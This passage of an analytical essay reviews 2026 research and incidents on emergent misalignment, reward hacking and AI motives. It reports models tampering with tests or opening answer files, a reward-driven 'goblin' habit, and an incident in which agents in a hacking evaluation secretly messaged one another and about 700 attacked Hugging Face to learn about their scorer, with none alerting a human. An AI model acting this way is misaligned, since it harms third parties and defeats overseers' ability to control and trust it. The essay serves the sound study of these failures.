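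Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, also found that harmful fine-tuning amplified internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four models. Turning up a single feature could produce misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those stories didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic pairs of instructions and responses based on the same content did. One explanation is that a villainous reply to a user implies that the assistant is a villain, while a story about a villain doesn't.

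If a model has become a villain, though, it should be villainous about everything. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, all of which a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. The paper used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each prompt lay from the centre of the harmful training examples. Another model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for evil from 0 to 100. Answers tended to be more evil when the prompt lay nearer to the training examples. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. For the same models before fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

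Models that had only been told to play an evil character showed no such trend, which suggests that fine-tuning does something different from a full change of persona. When Li and colleagues rewrote training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content, the effect weakened by 52.5% on average. They report the correlation at whichever layer of the network gave the best result, which inflates the figure somewhat, though many other layers also showed the trend. The scores are also rough, since the scoring model's correlation with human raters was only about 0.6.

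*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that four unrelated subjects shared one persona core, while Li and colleagues deny that there is a general misalignment direction. Differences in format may explain part of the conflict. Li and colleagues found very similar directions in models trained on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice, but almost no similarity between either of these directions and that of a model trained on insecure code.

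The self-descriptions of such models are just as uneven. Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned one Qwen model separately on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether a description of a clearly aligned AI or a clearly misaligned one fitted it better. The models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and extreme sports advice chose the misaligned AI in 96% to 100% of trials. The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned AI every time, yet they gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

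Those figures are based on the worst of ten answers, which can be bad even if most are fine. If each answer had a 20% chance of being harmful, at least one of the ten would be harmful about 89% of the time. The models evidently vary from run to run, like those in the error-incoherence experiments.

A persona theorist could say that the insecure-code model has taken on the familiar character of a self-righteous villain, who does harm while thinking well of himself. But a theory that fits both a villain who admits to being one and a villain who denies it predicts very little about what either will do next. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct and coherent, in which case some of the apparent malice would be a loss of that ability.

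Of the four differences, context-bound drives seem to fit the misbehaviour of current models best. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which models misbehaved only when prompted with certain words or in a certain context. After further harmless training, general tests no longer detected the problem, but the models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original training. People also behave badly in some settings and well in others, but it is hard to imagine a doctor becoming half as malicious because he had to write his advice as a computer program.

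Most of these studies measure models' answers to questions. To find out whether a model has a goal of doing harm, or has only learned to give harmful-sounding answers, a tester would need a task where doing harm has a downside for the model. This could be a long task in which sabotaging the user takes effort and lowers the model's chance of finishing. A model whose character includes a goal of hurting people should sometimes sabotage the user anyway, while one with only a nasty style should just do the task. Repeating the test on subjects close to the training examples and far from them would show whether any such goal depends on context.

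### Goblins

The closest thing to an alien goal in a widely used product is probably ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, after which ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, mostly in metaphors. By GPT-5.4 the increase was large enough for users to notice.

OpenAI found that responses to people who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as any other response. One of the rewards used in training was meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them.

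The reward applied to the Nerdy personality, but during training mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks later training on the model's own outputs helped the habit spread. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. Employees who tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

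Nobody at OpenAI intended this, although the reward encouraged it. The case closely resembles the imaginary assistant in the first section that comes to want closing sentences of eleven words. The habit also extended beyond a single word. OpenAI's search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The model had therefore learned something about a kind of creature, or perhaps a kind of joke.

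But a frequent behaviour isn't necessarily an end. Many writers overuse a pet phrase without valuing it, and mentioning goblins hardly interferes with the model's other work, so their frequency shows very little about how much it would give up for them. A tester could tell the model that any mention of an animal or monster will make the user's program fail. A verbal habit should fade as it does more harm. If goblins still appear, the tester should check whether they are scattered at random, like slips, or placed where they do no damage. Searching for safe places to mention goblins would be better evidence of a foreign end than anything OpenAI describes.

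### Cheating, and the attack on Hugging Face

Models have also become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations and to distinguish a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Ajeya Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) describes the typical publicly known case in early 2026 as a single agent that changed a test so that it would pass, or opened a file of answers it wasn't supposed to see.

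The agent may want a high score, or it may want to finish the job by whatever standard the test applies. Both motives produce the same cheating, so Turner's point about code that passes a test by hard-coding the expected answers applies here too. A tester could tell the agent that the automatic test is faulty and that a person will judge the work by trying it out. An agent that wants to finish the job should then ignore the test, and one that still tampers with it either wants the score or has a habit of making tests pass.

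In July 2026 the same kind of cheating happened on a much larger scale. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills with ExploitGym, in which each agent had to show that it could exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outside researchers, mainly from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and private reasoning. They described the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

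Most of the agents wanted information from Hugging Face about the program that scored the test. Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find that they were stealing the answers, but they already had a way to produce the answer to any task. They believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained an answer, and would fail them for cheating. (METR's understanding is that OpenAI hadn't implemented this check.)

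METR used AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 participants who joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining. A participant could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
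| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The counts add up to 367, so agents had between three and four reasons on average. METR's analysis classified the primary motive as understanding the scorer for around 60% of agents and as finding solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. METR warns that these two motives are often hard to separate and that it didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

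The agents behaved in a recognisable way, like students who find an exam impossible and try to learn how the examiner marks it. Many understood that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused or limited what they did. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

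Some agents also volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own attempts, so that others could learn from the results. Cotra writes that agents pressured each other into these sacrifices "in a very human way". They rarely tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

The altruism may be less striking than it looks. Several volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose, and one reasoned that sacrifice was rational because its own prospects were probably near zero. The agents may instead have cared about passing in general, so that another agent's pass counted for nearly as much as their own. To distinguish these explanations from altruism, a tester could vary whether the volunteer still has a good chance and whether the other agents are working on the same test. If another agent were writing a poem instead, an agent that wants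 passes should lose interest in helping it, while one with something like fellow feeling might still help.

If the agents joined the attack to learn about the scorer, then agents given the scorer's full code at the start should have far less reason to join. If they attack anyway, their stated reason wasn't the main one. A separate comparison could remove the scoring and ask agents for a report on the flaw, to see how much their behaviour depends on having a test to pass.

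The case for strange weights is that so many agents disregarded other people's property for the sake of one exercise. Some human hackers would do the same for fun, but probably not 700 out of 1,200 people picked for a job. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested a simpler description, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that talking to others, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do so. On that description, the agents' other misbehaviour came from giving the task too much weight.

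This is broadly what Carlsmith described the year before, since his list already included pursuit of the task itself. The goblins are strange but harmless, and the Hugging Face agents did harm for reasons that are easy to understand. None of the cases here combines a strange goal with a serious attempt to evade human control, so they don't contradict his claim about motives.

But a familiar motive now looks less reassuring. Cotra considers the incident far more severe than any earlier one on public record, both in what the agents achieved and in how concerning their motives were. She writes that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. This is her personal judgement, and it depends partly on her forecast that AI abilities will keep advancing extremely fast, but not on the agents wanting anything alien.

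### Garbled reasoning

Carlsmith's example of an AI that seems alien comes from the reasoning transcripts in a 2025 scheming study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. In some passages, the model considered whether to cheat and kept breaking off into phrases about "illusions" and "watchers", occasionally using the word "marinade". The transcripts gave Carlsmith a creepy sense of a "strange, alien mind", though he thinks how to interpret them is an open question.

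The odd phrases are evidence of foreign concepts if they stand for ideas that people lack. But they could also be shorthand, since training need not reward a model for reasoning in good English, or filler that has no effect on the answer.

An experimenter could tell these possibilities apart by editing the reasoning and letting the model continue from the edited version. If deleting a phrase changes nothing, it was filler. If a plain English paraphrase gives the same answers, the phrase was shorthand for something people already understand. A phrase is a candidate for a foreign concept only if it affects the answer in a consistent way and no paraphrase can replace it. Even then, the concept might serve an ordinary goal, such as getting away with cheating, as AlphaZero's ideas about chess serve the goal of winning.

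The agents in the Hugging Face incident also wrote some reasoning that METR's investigators couldn't fully interpret, and the published excerpts mark where the investigators were unsure. They could still tell what most of the agents were trying to do. A model could also pursue an alien goal while writing clear reasoning.

### The motives people can recognise

All of these cases became public because somebody noticed something and had a name for it. The goblin investigation began with complaints that the chatbot was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked for the words to be included. Those words are easy to search for, but the same check would have found nothing if a model had become fixated on a certain sentence rhythm or on a pattern that no one has a word for.

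METR's classification has a similar limit, because its categories are human ones such as assignment, exploration and helping. A motive without a human name would have had to go into one of them, most likely "opportunistic exploration". METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to come across something interesting. This was probably curiosity, but we would also call it curiosity if the agents were looking for something we couldn't recognise. Mazeika and colleagues' measurements of AI preferences have the same problem, since a model could only rank outcomes that the researchers had thought to write down.

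Carlsmith makes the same point about attempts to read a model's internal activity. Researchers often find representations that people can understand, but he concedes that the selection effects are serious, because researchers are more likely to report what they can read.

The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because people share bizarre transcripts and ignore the thousands of conversations in which a chatbot behaved sensibly. Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment treat each strange episode as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the absence of more such episodes as evidence that it is easy.

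How much we can learn from the misbehaviour of current models depends on how likely we would be to notice a foreign goal. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model has one, and then nobody reports one. If people would notice it 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 9%. If they would notice it only 20% of the time, it falls to about 44%. Carlsmith's argument is therefore good for drives that would show up in ordinary use, but much weaker for drives that look like something else or that a model has had no opportunity to act on.

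A model's own account of its motives is also unreliable evidence. In the study by Weckauff and colleagues, the insecure-code model had to pick out its own answer from a pair. It recognised its harmless answers 97% of the time but its most harmful ones only 14% of the time, so asking it about its motives would have revealed little. Self-reports from the models that did call themselves misaligned are not much more reliable, because, as Weckauff and colleagues point out, a model playing a malicious character can say that it is malicious without any knowledge of its internal states.

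When the Hugging Face agents wrote their reasoning, they believed that an automatic scorer might read their transcripts. They still discussed their cheating quite openly, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid detection by people. It is therefore unlikely that they were deliberately hiding some further motive, though an agent can also sincerely write down a reason that had no effect on what it did. METR also relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the ExploitGym runs, and says it would have had difficulty telling if that model was misleading it.

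Tracing a behaviour back to its training avoids some of these problems. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

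OpenAI's audit of the goblins compared outputs with and without words such as "goblin" and found the reward that gave higher scores to outputs containing them, without asking the model anything. But the auditors had to know which words to look for. To find a fixation that nobody has identified, they would have to compare one model's outputs with the next model's and investigate every unintended difference, including those that seem unimportant.
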